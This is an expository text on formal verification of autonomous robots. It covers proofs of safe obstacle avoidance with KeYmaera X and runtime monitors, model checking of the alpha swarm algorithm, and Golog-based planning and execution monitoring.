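In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, an earlier version of the work, Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer (2013) asked how much a robot has to know about the goals and constraints of other vehicles to avoid blame for a collision. Their theorems need only one number for passive safety and three for passive friendly safety. The designer can supply all three, and the robot never has to work out what anyone intends.

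Passive safety can also be too strict. A robot with something close behind it would have to stop, even if driving on would increase the distance between them. For roads with lanes, the 2017 paper adds passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, but the robot must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its curve.

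### How far away is far enough?

Everything now depends on D, the gap that the robot must have before it may accelerate. Suppose the robot and the obstacle are heading straight for each other. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the full ε seconds before it can decide to brake. In that time it covers

vε + Aε²/2

and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking from that speed at the rate b takes (v + Aε)/b seconds, over a distance of

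(v + Aε)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Together, these make the safe distance from a fixed obstacle:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

A moving obstacle can approach at speed V until the robot has stopped, which takes ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds. It covers at most

V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) = Vv/b + (A/b + 1)εV

Adding this gives the safe distance for passive safety:

D = v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

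Suppose the robot and the obstacle both move at 1 m/s, and the robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every tenth of a second. If it accelerates until its next decision, it covers 0.105 m and reaches 1.1 m/s. It then needs another 0.605 m to stop, so its safe distance from a fixed obstacle is 0.71 m. Stopping takes 1.2 seconds in all, during which a moving obstacle covers 1.2 m, so D is 1.91 m.

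Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave an extra distance of V²/(2bₒ) + τV. This is one metre for a pedestrian who walks at 1 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s².

The original dynamic window algorithm used only the first term, v²/(2b), which is half a metre here, and ignored the reaction time. The attempt to prove it safe revealed how much was missing. The published examples also need some care, because the theorem prover checked the formula but not the appendix that contains them. For a robot like this one with ε = 0.05, a table in that appendix to the 2017 paper gives the minimum distance from a moving obstacle as 0.61 m, although the formula gives 1.70 m. All five distances in the table match those for fixed obstacles.

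The appendix also gives the highest speed at which this robot may still accelerate, and those figures do fit the formula. In a corridor with 1.25 m to the nearest obstacle, the limit is 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves and 0.77 m/s if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 m/s. The second doorway limit is so low because the robot must allow for an obstacle moving straight at it.

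Some of this caution comes from simplifications. The proof measures the gap along whichever of two fixed axes gives the larger value, so an obstacle on the diagonal may have to be up to √2 times as far away (2.70 m instead of 1.91 m). The robot in this model can also only accelerate fully or brake fully. In a refined version, it can choose any acceleration in between, and that value replaces A in the formula. A robot coasting at 1 m/s then needs only 1.70 m, so it no longer has to brake hard at 1.90 m.

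### What the theorem prover does

The derivation covers one straight-line encounter and one decision. To show that the robot is safe over any number of decisions, the proof needs an invariant, as the proof about the tree did. For passive safety, it is:

v ≠ 0 → gap > v²/(2b) + Vv/b

That is, while the robot is moving, it could still stop in time if it braked now. The proof then has three steps. The invariant holds at the start because the robot starts at rest. It implies safety because a gap larger than a positive number is larger than zero. Each round preserves it, whichever option the robot takes.

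If the robot **brakes**, then after t seconds it has moved vt − bt²/2 and the obstacle has moved at most Vt, so the gap has shrunk by at most vt − bt²/2 + Vt. The robot is now slower by bt, so the room it needs has fallen to (v − bt)²/(2b) + V(v − bt)/b, which is less than before by exactly vt − bt²/2 + Vt. The gap is therefore still larger than the robot needs.

**Stay.** The robot isn't moving, so the invariant requires nothing.

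**Drive.** The robot took this option only because the gap was larger than D. After t seconds, the gap has shrunk by at most vt + At²/2 + Vt, and the robot needs a gap of (v + At)²/(2b) + V(v + At)/b to brake safely. The two amounts add up to D when t = ε and to less before that, so the gap is still large enough.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X makes the same argument for every curve the robot might take. To prove a claim about α ∪ β, it proves the claim for α and for β separately, and it keeps splitting the program this way until only motion and arithmetic are left. Mitsch and colleagues avoid solving the equations of motion by proving that the robot stays within a square around its last position, whose size depends on how far it could have driven. They also replace the sine and cosine of its heading with two ordinary variables, because no algorithm can decide all statements of arithmetic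 that include trigonometric functions. An algorithm can decide the remaining inequalities between real numbers, though slowly.

The proof of passive safety needed 12 lines of human-written hints. KeYmaera X expanded them into 51,956 proof steps in 268 seconds, including 229 seconds on the inequalities. Static safety took 89 seconds, passive friendly safety 407 and passive orientation safety 1,006. An error in the prover could undermine these proofs, so KeYmaera X passes every step through a small core whose logic other researchers have checked in two independent theorem provers.

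Mitsch and colleagues call the invariants the most important insight in all their proofs. KeYmaera X can find some automatically, but users often have to supply them. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) adds rules to the logic for a related question, whether some choice of control can always keep a system within a given region. The rules reduce that question to an inequality about rates of change. They also cover control barrier functions, which control engineers already use for this. KeYmaera X does not include the rules yet.

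The 2017 paper also proves some liveness properties. One theorem covers a robot at a crossing that an obstacle may reach first. It must assume that the obstacle never drops below some minimum speed, because an obstacle that stopped in the crossing would block the robot forever. This is an ⟨α⟩ theorem, so it shows only that the robot can get across, like Belle's weak plans. A further theorem shows that if the controller accelerates whenever the obstacle has passed, every run gets the robot across by a deadline.

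### Uncertain position, speed and brakes

So far the robot has known its own position and speed exactly, and its brakes have done what the controller asked. Mitsch and colleagues drop each of these assumptions in turn and prove passive safety again with a larger D. With the same numbers as before, the distances are:

| What is uncertain | Change to the formula | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.91 m |
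| Position, by up to 0.1 m | add 0.1 m | 2.01 m |
| Speed, by up to 0.1 m/s (measured as 1 m/s) | replace v by v + 0.1 | 2.14 m |
| Motor and brakes, which may deliver as little as half | replace b by b/2 | 3.62 m |

A robot needs far more clearance to allow for weak brakes than for poor measurements. The worst case is a robot that accelerates at full power on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch.

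These proofs use fixed limits on each error, with no probabilities. If a designer takes a limit from statistics, such as a range that contains 95 per cent of the measurements, the proof gives only a probability of safety.

Another variant lets obstacles change speed and direction any number of times between two of the robot's decisions. The safe distance stays the same, because D already allows for the worst possible obstacle motion throughout.

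### When the robot does not match the model

Like the proof about the door, these theorems apply to the real robot only as far as the model matches it. If the robot brakes at 0.7 m/s² on a wet floor but the designer set b = 1 in the formula, D is too short. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), an account of the method by its developers, acknowledges this limitation.

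ModelPlex is a method for deriving runtime monitors from the proof. A monitor compares two successive sets of measurements and checks whether the model allows the change from the first to the second. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains why this is enough. The proof, done in advance, shows that every state the model can reach is safe, and the monitor shows that the state just measured is one of them. The proof therefore applies to the real machine at that moment and doesn't have to be repeated while the robot drives.

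Running the model would be too slow, so KeYmaera X converts it into a formula that needs only arithmetic, and proves the conversion correct. For the passively safe robot, the part that checks decisions requires the obstacle's measured speed to be at most V. It also requires the controller to have braked fully without changing anything else, stayed at rest, or accelerated with a gap larger than D. A second part, the plant monitor ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the physical system), checks whether the robot and its surroundings then moved as the equations allow. If either check fails, the robot falls back on a safe action, usually braking.

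Engineers had a method for supervising an untrusted controller and switching to a trusted fallback before ModelPlex, called Simplex. ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and it checks the physics as well as the controller. VeriPhy deals with mistakes that could arise in turning the formula into code on a chip, such as rounding errors. It translates the monitor and the fallback into machine code, with a chain of proofs that the code still does what the model allows.

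The controller itself then needs no proof, so engineers can rewrite it every week or use a neural network, as in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025).

### Driving with a monitor

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, proved that a simulated car follows a path within a given tolerance and is within the speed limits when it reaches each waypoint. They also proved that it can always reach the next waypoint, as long as it is still moving and hasn't driven past it. Whoever chooses the waypoints is responsible for avoiding obstacles. The first proof, of safety, took 279 interactions with KeYmaera X, and the second took 589. Both represent tolerances and delays as symbols, so nobody has to repeat them for another vehicle of the same type.

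The car drove three courses in AirSim, a simulator whose physics is more detailed than the model, with a tolerance of 1 m. Bohrer and colleagues compared a crude controller, which switches between hard left and hard right, with three versions of a smoother one that steers in proportion to the error. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table shows how often each monitor's condition failed, with the slowest smooth controller representing its type:

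| Course | Driver | Average speed | Decision check failed | Plant check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | crude | 4.3 m/s | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| | smooth | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| | human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | crude | 3.8 m/s | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| | smooth | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| | human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Fast, wide curves | crude | did not finish | – | – |
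| | smooth | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| | human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

No run broke a safety requirement. The decisions were nearly always acceptable, and most of the failed checks came from the car moving in ways the simple model doesn't allow. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the smooth controllers on the first two courses. But on the fast course, the plant check failed 66 per cent of the time, so the safe runs there are a good test result that doesn't follow from the theorem.

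Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied the same approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. He examined the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. Its control law was too complicated to prove anything about, so he adapted Bohrer's model, which allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits, and proved safety and liveness again for the adapted model. To check whether Autoware stays within those limits, he recorded simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and compared the recordings with the model's conditions. The car reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The monitors that made these checks ran only after the drives, so they could not have stopped the car. Like Bohrer's, his experiments took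 place entirely in simulators.

### Too late, or looking at the wrong thing

Monitors work best when the fault is in the controller. Suppose the robot from the earlier example is moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 1.80 m, and a bug makes its controller command more speed. The monitor rejects the command before it reaches the motor because the gap is smaller than D, which is 1.91 m. The robot brakes instead, which is certain to work because the gap is larger than the 1.50 m the invariant requires.

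The monitor can detect a broken assumption only after it has been broken. Suppose the gap is just over 1.91 m and the robot has rightly begun to accelerate. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1 m/s then starts running at 4 m/s. At the next check, a tenth of a second later, the monitor detects the excess speed and the robot brakes. The gap is now about 1.4 m, and the robot needs 1.1 seconds to stop. They collide 0.28 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.8 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that braking after a failed plant check lacks the strong guarantee without further assumptions. The designer could set V to 4 m/s from the start, but D would then be 5.51 m, and the robot would stand still in the corridor for much of the day.

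A monitor also depends on the robot's sensors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to robots whose sensors reveal only part of the true state. Such methods can allow for a position that is wrong by up to 10 cm, but that margin doesn't cover an obstacle the sensors miss. If a laser beam passes through a glass door, the scanner measures five metres to the wall behind it. This is more than the required 1.91 metres, so the monitor lets the robot accelerate into the glass.

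## Can simple robots misbehave as a group?

The collision proofs treated everything around the robot as an obstacle. When many robots share a task, their designer also has requirements for the group, and the group can break these even when every robot follows its own rules.

A robot swarm is a collection of simple, usually identical robots that work together without an overall controller. Designers like swarms for contaminated sites and space missions because the mission can continue after a few cheap robots are lost. But it is hard to work out what many copies of a small program will do together. In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005), Winfield, Sa and colleagues say it is very difficult to specify a swarm's overall behaviour in terms of what its individual robots do.

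### The alpha algorithm

Nembrini's alpha algorithm (2005) is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts a message. Robots within range reply, and the sender counts the replies. If the count falls below a threshold α, the robot may be leaving the swarm, so it turns round. Once the count recovers, the robot turns in a random direction to keep the swarm from clumping.

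RoboStar, a research group at the University of York, has verified a model of this algorithm against requirements on a single robot. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked the swarm instead. They put two or three robots on a square grid that wraps round, so that a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot heads north, south, east or west, and its radio reaches the eight squares around it. With α = 1, a robot counts as connected if at least one other robot is in those squares. It is always in one of two modes:

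- **Forward:** if connected, it moves one square ahead. If not, it turns round, starts back and switches to coherence mode.
- **Coherence:** if not connected, it keeps moving ahead. If connected, it turns left or right and switches to forward mode.

A robot whose way is blocked sidesteps and keeps its heading. The robots start in different squares, all connected. With conᵢ for "robot i is connected", the requirement for three robots is:

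□◇con₁ ∧ □◇con₂ ∧ □◇con₃

A robot that loses contact must eventually regain it. This is a liveness property, so to show a violation, a model checker has to find a run that returns to an earlier state without the robot reconnecting in between, which the robots could repeat forever.

The model checker found such a run for three robots on a 5 by 5 grid, with all of them moving at the same time. Robots 1 and 2 head north throughout, and robot 3 starts out heading south. The first number in each pair is the column and the second is the row, counting from 0, with north as up:

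| State | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | What robot 3 does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | connected, drives south |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (1,4) | no neighbour, turns and drives north |
| 3 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,0) | no neighbour, drives north |
| 4 | (0,3) | (0,4) | (1,1) | the same |
| 5 | (0,4) | (0,0) | (1,2) | the same |
| 6 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,3) | the same |
| 7 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (1,4) | the same |
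| 8 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,0) | as in state 3 |

Robot 3 turns back as soon as it loses contact, but by then the others have moved on, and all three travel at the same speed. On an endless floor it would follow two squares behind robot 1 forever. Robots 1 and 2 are still in contact with each other, so neither turns.

With two robots this can't happen, because both lose contact at the same time, so both turn round and they meet again. With three, one robot can lose contact with the other two while they stay in contact with each other.

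### What each robot can tell

No robot in this run breaks a rule, so checking the robots one at a time would not reveal the fault. The robots could not detect it themselves either. From state 2 on, robot 1 counts one neighbour, as it would at the end of an unbroken line of three. So by Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition, the count carries neither the information that the swarm is whole nor the information that it has split. Robot 3 detects that it has no neighbour, but a robot that will be back in range one step later would detect the same thing.

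A robot with a long-range radio and a model of how the others move could work out that it will never catch up with them. The robots in the alpha algorithm have neither, so someone outside the swarm has to do this analysis.

The outside analyst can also get the requirement wrong. Suppose four robots start together, then two drive north side by side while the other two drive south. Each robot always has a neighbour, so the formula holds even though the swarm has split in half. Dixon and colleagues point out this weakness, which doesn't affect their own results because they checked at most three robots. For larger swarms, the specification would have to require that a chain of radio links join every robot to every other.

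### Which cases failed

The result also depended on how the model represented time. Dixon and colleagues tried four versions, on grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 for two robots, and on 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 for three:

| How the robots take their steps | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any robot may take many steps in a row, but each moves infinitely often | fails | fails |
| Each robot moves once per round, in any order | fails | fails |
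| Each robot moves once per round, in a fixed order | fails | fails |
| All robots move at the same time | holds | fails |

Dixon and colleagues expected the first version to be the most realistic because real robots have no shared clock, but it allows one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stands still. In one failing run, the first robot ends up driving west forever and the second south. Even when the robots take turns in a fixed order, a robot may have to wait for its turn before reacting to lost contact. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their radio several times per movement step, so the researchers concluded that the last version was the best model.

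That argument is sensible, but it makes equal speed an environment assumption of the two-robot result. If one robot has a weak battery and drives at half speed, the model no longer describes the pair, so the result doesn't apply.

Changing the settings didn't stop the three robots from misbehaving. When the radio reached two squares instead of one, a robot could still end up trailing the other two. When α was 2, meaning each robot needed both others in range, the model checker found a run in which all three drive north forever in coherence mode. Two are next to each other and the third is out of range, so each robot behaves as if it were returning to a swarm somewhere ahead.

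Nembrini had already described this fault, which occurs when the only link between one part of a swarm and the rest breaks, and his later beta algorithm deals with it. Dixon and colleagues' model checker found the fault without guidance on where to look, which is some evidence that the method works.

### Why not simply check a bigger swarm?

A robot on a 5 by 5 grid can be in 25 squares, with four headings and two modes, which makes 200 states. Each additional robot multiplies the total by 200. For r robots on an n by n grid, the number of joint states is about

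(n × n × 4 × 2)ʳ

Two robots on the smallest grid have 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million, and five have 320 billion. This growth, called state explosion, is worse on larger grids. Three robots on an 8 by 8 grid have about 134 million joint states, or 2.8 billion if the model also records whose turn it is. When all robots moved at once, the checks took less than a second with two robots, but more than an hour with three on the 6 by 6 grid. Simulated swarms running the alpha algorithm typically have 40 robots, which would have about 10¹⁰⁸ joint states on an 8 by 8 grid.

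Some of these states differ in ways that don't matter. On a grid that wraps round, moving the whole swarm two squares east doesn't affect its behaviour, so the model only has to record the robots' positions relative to each other. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) applied this idea to the alpha algorithm and cut the time for one check of three robots on a 6 by 6 grid from almost ten hours to seven minutes. This reduction makes it possible to check larger grids, but every extra robot still multiplies the number of states.

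### Counting robots instead of tracking them

If the robots are identical, an analyst can record how many are in each state and ignore which ones they are. Suppose 40 robots are collecting food, and each is in one of five states: resting, searching, grabbing, homing or depositing. Tracking each robot individually gives 5⁴⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁷, while counting the robots in each state reduces that to 135,751.

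Dixon and colleagues report that Konur, Dixon and Fisher checked probabilistic properties of a foraging swarm, including some about its energy, in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012). Their model counts how many robots are doing each activity but doesn't record where the robots are.

The saving is so large because the model leaves out positions. In the alpha algorithm positions matter, so each robot has 200 possible states instead of five. Counting then reduces the joint states of five robots from 320 billion to 2.8 billion, which is still a lot.

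Counting also discards information about which robot is which, and the connectedness property depends on that information. If the number of robots out of contact is always one, different robots may be dropping out briefly and returning, which the property allows, or the same robot may be lost forever, which it forbids. In the 2020 talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon says that counting models help as long as nobody needs to identify each individual robot.

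### A result for any number of robots

Dixon also asks how to be sure that a property verified for n robots still holds for n + 1. Parameterised verification seeks one result that covers swarms of every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, combined it with a coarse form of counting. To check whether a robot always reconnects, their abstract model tracks one robot individually. For all the others, it stores only which states have at least one robot in them, so the model stays the same size however many robots there are.

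When a robot leaves a state, this abstract model doesn't record whether others remain there, so it allows both possibilities. It therefore includes everything a swarm of any size can do, and perhaps some things no swarm can do. If the property holds in the model, it holds for every swarm. A failure in the model doesn't yet show that a swarm can fail, because it might come from a run that no swarm can produce.

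The property failed for the alpha algorithm, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program then looked for a cutoff. A cutoff is a swarm size c for which a property of the kind being checked holds for c robots exactly when it holds for every larger swarm. To test a candidate, the program compares a real swarm of c robots with an abstract model that tracks c − 1 robots individually. If the real swarm can reproduce the relevant behaviour of the abstract one, and extra robots could never block that behaviour, c is a cutoff.

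On a 5 by 5 grid, the program found a cutoff of 3 in about nine minutes, then checked swarms of one, two and three robots. A single robot fails because it has no one to connect to, two robots succeed, and three fail. Since 3 is a cutoff, the alpha algorithm fails for every swarm of more than two robots. The model checker could not have checked all the larger swarms directly, because it ran out of time at seven robots.

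In the failing run, two robots go east and one goes west, then turns and follows them forever. It is easy to see why more robots don't help, because any extra robot can simply go east with the pair. (Kouvaros and Lomuscio give α as 2, but their results fit α = 1, since a robot in a swarm of two can't have two neighbours.)

This method doesn't always work, because some swarms have no cutoff and the search for one may never end. Other programs would face the same limit, because no algorithm can solve the problem for all systems. The robots must also be identical, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio had to leave out collision avoidance, so their robots can share a square. The result covers any number of robots but only one size of grid. A theorem by Dixon and colleagues partly addresses this last limit. If all robots move at once and a failing run doesn't depend on the grid wrapping round, the same failure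 occurs on every larger grid. They have no matching theorem for successes, so the good result for two robots covers only the grids they tried.

### Models, simulations and real swarms

Dixon and colleagues wrote a simulation in which robots move over a much larger area, to see whether the grid had caused the failures. When they started it from the conditions in each failing run with simultaneous movement, they reproduced a failure of the same form. The two-robot runs also resemble the behaviour of real robots, which drive apart, turn back and meet again.

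The comparison is weaker for ordinary swarms. Published simulations used around 40 robots with α set to 5, 10 or 15. When α is 10, a robot reacts if it has fewer than ten neighbours, which happens long before it is alone. Some simulated runs of larger swarms also fail to stay together. But the model checker shows only that a failing run exists, and a designer choosing α also needs to know how often runs fail.

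Much swarm research is never tested on a real swarm outdoors. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on multi-robot systems and found that only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent included one with more than three drones. They ran 140 outdoor flights of their own, including six with swarms of eight drones.

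In those flights, each drone repeatedly computed a box containing every position and velocity it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error, and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it took avoiding action. Each check took about half a second, mostly for the broadcast. None of the eight drones collided.

So the members of a group can check some group requirements themselves, such as avoiding collisions. Every collision between drones involves a particular pair, and either drone can compare the two boxes. Drones about to collide are also close together, which is when their radios work best. Staying connected is harder to check. A robot that has lost the swarm is out of radio range, so it can't receive messages showing where the others are, and the others can't receive messages that would show it is missing.

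## What can a robot establish by its own reasoning?

The drones calculated in flight where they might be four seconds later, because nobody could have done it before they took off. Lin and Levesque's theorem guarantees that a fixed program can replace a robot's reasoning, but only when the designer has the goal and the action theory in advance.

The designer of a robot that serves coffee in an office can't know who will ask for coffee next Tuesday, so the robot receives its goals after deployment. The designer also can't know which kitchen will have run out of cups, and the robot learns that only when it gets there. Even when the designer knows every fact that could matter, there may be too many combinations to list. If each of 20 people may or may not have a request waiting, there are over a million combinations, and every extra person doubles the number. Sometimes one rule covers them all,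 such as serving whoever asked first, and then the designer should use it. Otherwise, the robot can store the facts and work out what to do in the case it meets. In terms of Levesque and Reiter's question, the robot then has to know things that only the designer would otherwise need to know.

### Working backwards from a question

The basic computation is projection, which determines whether a condition will hold after a sequence of actions. Levesque and Lakemeyer point out that legality reduces to it, because an action is possible if its precondition holds just before it. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008), in *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, describe a coffee robot that is simple enough to do this by hand. At the start it holds no coffee and its queue of requests is empty. In their worked example, the queue has room for two requests. The preconditions are:

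- A person can request coffee only if the queue isn't full.
- The robot can select a person's request only if it is first in the queue.
- The robot can pick up coffee only if it isn't holding any, and can bring coffee to someone only if it is.

One axiom gives the effect of any action a on whether the robot is holding coffee:

holding after a ↔ a = pick up ∨ (holding before a ∧ a is not a delivery)

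Suppose Ann asks for coffee, and the robot needs to work out whether it can then select her request, pick up coffee and bring it to her. It can answer questions like this by regression, which works backwards. Each statement about a later moment is replaced with an equivalent statement about the moment before, until all the statements are about the starting situation.

To bring the coffee, the robot must be holding it. The robot picked the coffee up in the action just before, so by the axiom it is holding the coffee regardless of what happened earlier.

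**Picking it up** requires empty hands. The robot has stored the fact that its hands were empty at the start. The two earlier actions, Ann's request and its selection, are neither pickups nor deliveries, so the robot's hands are still empty.

Selecting the request requires Ann to be first in the queue. Her request puts her first if the queue was empty before it, and the stored facts also include that the queue was empty.

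So the whole sequence is legal. The logician Raymond Reiter proved that, for theories of this form, the original statement follows from the action theory exactly when the regressed statement follows from the facts about the starting state. A robot can use the same computation to predict whether an action would harm someone, as a later section discusses.

Regression becomes slow when a robot has performed many actions, because the robot has to work back through all of them to find out whether something is true now. Levesque and Lakemeyer give the example of a robot that has performed millions. The robot can instead update its stored facts after each action, which they call progression, and it can do this while it is moving. But it then loses the record of how things used to be, and for some action theories, no update expressible in the same logic keeps everything the robot would need.

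Many systems gain speed by assuming that anything they can't derive is false. If a robot does this and has no record of a chair in the corridor, it concludes that there is no chair. Levesque and Lakemeyer call this a very strong assumption for a robot, and describe a compromise in which the robot answers a question only once its sensors have supplied enough information to settle it.

### Programs with choices left open

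A robot could plan from scratch by searching for any legal sequence of actions that reaches its goal. With ten actions to choose from at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten actions. Golog, a programming language developed at the University of Toronto, reduces the search by letting a programmer write most of the behaviour and leave particular choices to the robot.

*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski) gives a Golog program for stacking lettered blocks into a tower that spells either "paris" or "rome" from the top down. For "rome", the robot picks any "e" block on the table with nothing on top of it, puts an "m" on it, then an "o", then an "r". The program doesn't specify which word to build or which of several "m" blocks to use. If the table has no "p", a robot that starts on "paris" will stack four blocks before it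 finds that the "p" is missing.

De Giacomo and Levesque, in *An Incremental Interpreter for High-Level Programs with Sensing*, reduce the difficulty to one line:

(a | b); δ; p?

The robot does either a or b, then runs δ, a very long program with no choices in it. When δ ends, p must be true. Suppose a is taking a large trolley, b is taking a small one, δ is a round of 200 offices, and p is that every dirty cup is back in the kitchen. The large trolley might not fit through the door of office 180, and the small one might fill up at office 150.

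With full lookahead, the robot reasons through all 200 offices before it leaves the kitchen, so one early choice can cause an unacceptable delay. With step-by-step execution, it takes either trolley at random and sets off. If the choice was wrong, the program fails because the robot can't undo what it has already done. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski call the first kind of interpreter cautious and the second brave.

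Sensors make lookahead harder. If δ contains a yes/no reading, the robot can't take the reading in advance, so it has to consider both answers. Ten such readings can give 1,024 courses of events. If δ repeats something until a reading changes, the number of courses has no limit, and the robot would have to find an invariant, as the analyst did for the tree-chopping controller.

De Giacomo and Levesque's solution is a search operator, written Σ, that marks the part of a program where the robot should look ahead:

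Σ[(a | b); r?]; δ; p?

Here r is a condition that the robot can check without considering δ, such as that the trolley is narrower than the narrowest door and big enough for 200 cups. The robot finds a choice that makes r true, commits to it and runs δ without further reasoning. The programmer has to choose a suitable r, and if r is true but p is false, the program fails. Someone outside the robot therefore has to show that r is enough to ensure p. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski suggest a similar division of labour for programs with sensors, in which the programmer may already have proved that the program finishes whatever the readings are.

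### A plan the robot can't follow

Even careful lookahead can approve a plan that leaves the robot stuck. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog*, give this example:

(a; if φ then b else c) | d

Suppose a robot has a parcel for Ann. It can leave the parcel at reception (d), or take the lift to her floor (a) and then turn left (b) if her office is on the left (φ) or right (c) if it isn't. All four actions are always possible, but the robot doesn't know whether φ will be true after it does a.

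Wherever Ann's office is, there is some way to complete the lift plan, so the plan satisfies the search operator, just as leaving the parcel at reception does. But when the robot gets out of the lift, it doesn't know which way to turn, like the treasure hunter in front of two doors.

De Giacomo and colleagues therefore require a plan to be epistemically feasible. At every point the robot can reach in the plan, it must know either that it has finished or which single step comes next. By the usual definition, the robot knows a statement if it is true in every situation compatible with what the robot knew at the start and what its sensors have since returned. If the action theory also guarantees that such a plan can finish, the robot can carry it out whatever its sensors return. The lift plan becomes feasible if the robot reads the sign by the lift before it turns.

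One simple kind of feasible plan is a tree, which branches only on something the robot has just sensed. A tree has no loops, so a robot following one can't fell a trunk of unknown thickness. A robot following the looping plan can, but that plan fails the belief-state test described earlier. In *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues propose a definition of knowing how that the looping plan satisfies. It requires that, for each possible trunk taken separately, the robot cuts through it knowing what to do at each step.

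This definition gives the right answer but no way for the robot to compute it. Because there are infinitely many thicknesses to cover, somebody still has to find an induction like the one in the earlier proof.

### When the world departs from the model

All of this reasoning uses the robot's model of the world, which can become wrong while the robot is working. In the tower example, another agent sometimes moves blocks when the robot isn't looking. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski consider letting the robot give up, or asking the programmer to anticipate every such interference in the program. They expect such a program to be hard to write, and prefer to add a general method called execution monitoring.

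After each action or test, the robot compares what it senses with what its model predicts. Suppose it is stacking lettered blocks to spell "rome" and has put an "m" on an "e". If somebody then moves a spare "p" across the table, the rest of the program will still work, so the robot carries on. If somebody puts the "p" on top of the "m", the robot can no longer add the "o". It then plans how to return the blocks to where they would have been without the interference, carries out that plan and resumes its program.

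This monitor is part of the robot's own reasoning, unlike the collision monitors described earlier, which check conditions that engineers derived from a proof. It depends on the action theory to predict what the sensors should return and to determine which differences matter. If the theory omits that a stack of four blocks falls over when someone bumps the table, the repair plan won't account for it. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski also assume that the robot observes every outside interference. They show how the robot could instead infer interference from its effects, but it would still have to sense those effects.

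Monitoring also does not guarantee that the robot ever finishes the tower. Someone who undoes every repair can keep the robot working forever, so a proof that it finishes needs an assumption about how often people interfere.

### Proving properties of every run

A robot uses its action theory to predict what will happen if it takes certain actions. An analyst can use the same theory to reason about every run that the robot's program allows, without first building a simpler model. Early researchers did this by hand, according to the 2024 overview *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*. Claßen and Lakemeyer automated part of the work for programs that never terminate.

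Their coffee robot runs such a program. It repeats one cycle forever: if the queue isn't empty, it selects the next request, picks up coffee and delivers it, and otherwise it waits for a while. New requests can arrive at any moment. Claßen and Lakemeyer give two properties that follow from the action theory:

- In every run, whenever someone requests coffee, the robot eventually selects that person's request.
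- There is a run in which the robot never selects any request.

The first property holds because the queue is finite and the robot serves people in order. Once the queue is full, no more requests are possible in the theory, so the robot must act next. If a third person presses the button while two are waiting, that doesn't count as a request in the theory, so the property remains true even though the third person gets no coffee.

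The automatic method accepts only formulas of a restricted form, so it can check the other property but not that one. It first builds a graph of the program with three points: Ready, Selected (the robot has chosen a request) and Carrying. The arrows between them are actions, each labelled with the condition under which it can happen.

The method begins by supposing that a run without any selections could continue from every point. In each round, it keeps that supposition only where some possible next action, other than selecting a request, leads to a place where the supposition still holds. Regression turns this into a condition on the present state. For Ready, the condition develops as follows:

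1. After one round, the queue must not be full. The robot can wait if the queue is empty, and if one request is waiting, another can arrive.
2. After two rounds, the queue must be empty. If one request is waiting, the only way to put off selecting it is for another to arrive, which fills the queue and leaves the robot no alternative.
3. From then on the condition stays the same, because a robot with an empty queue can go on waiting forever.

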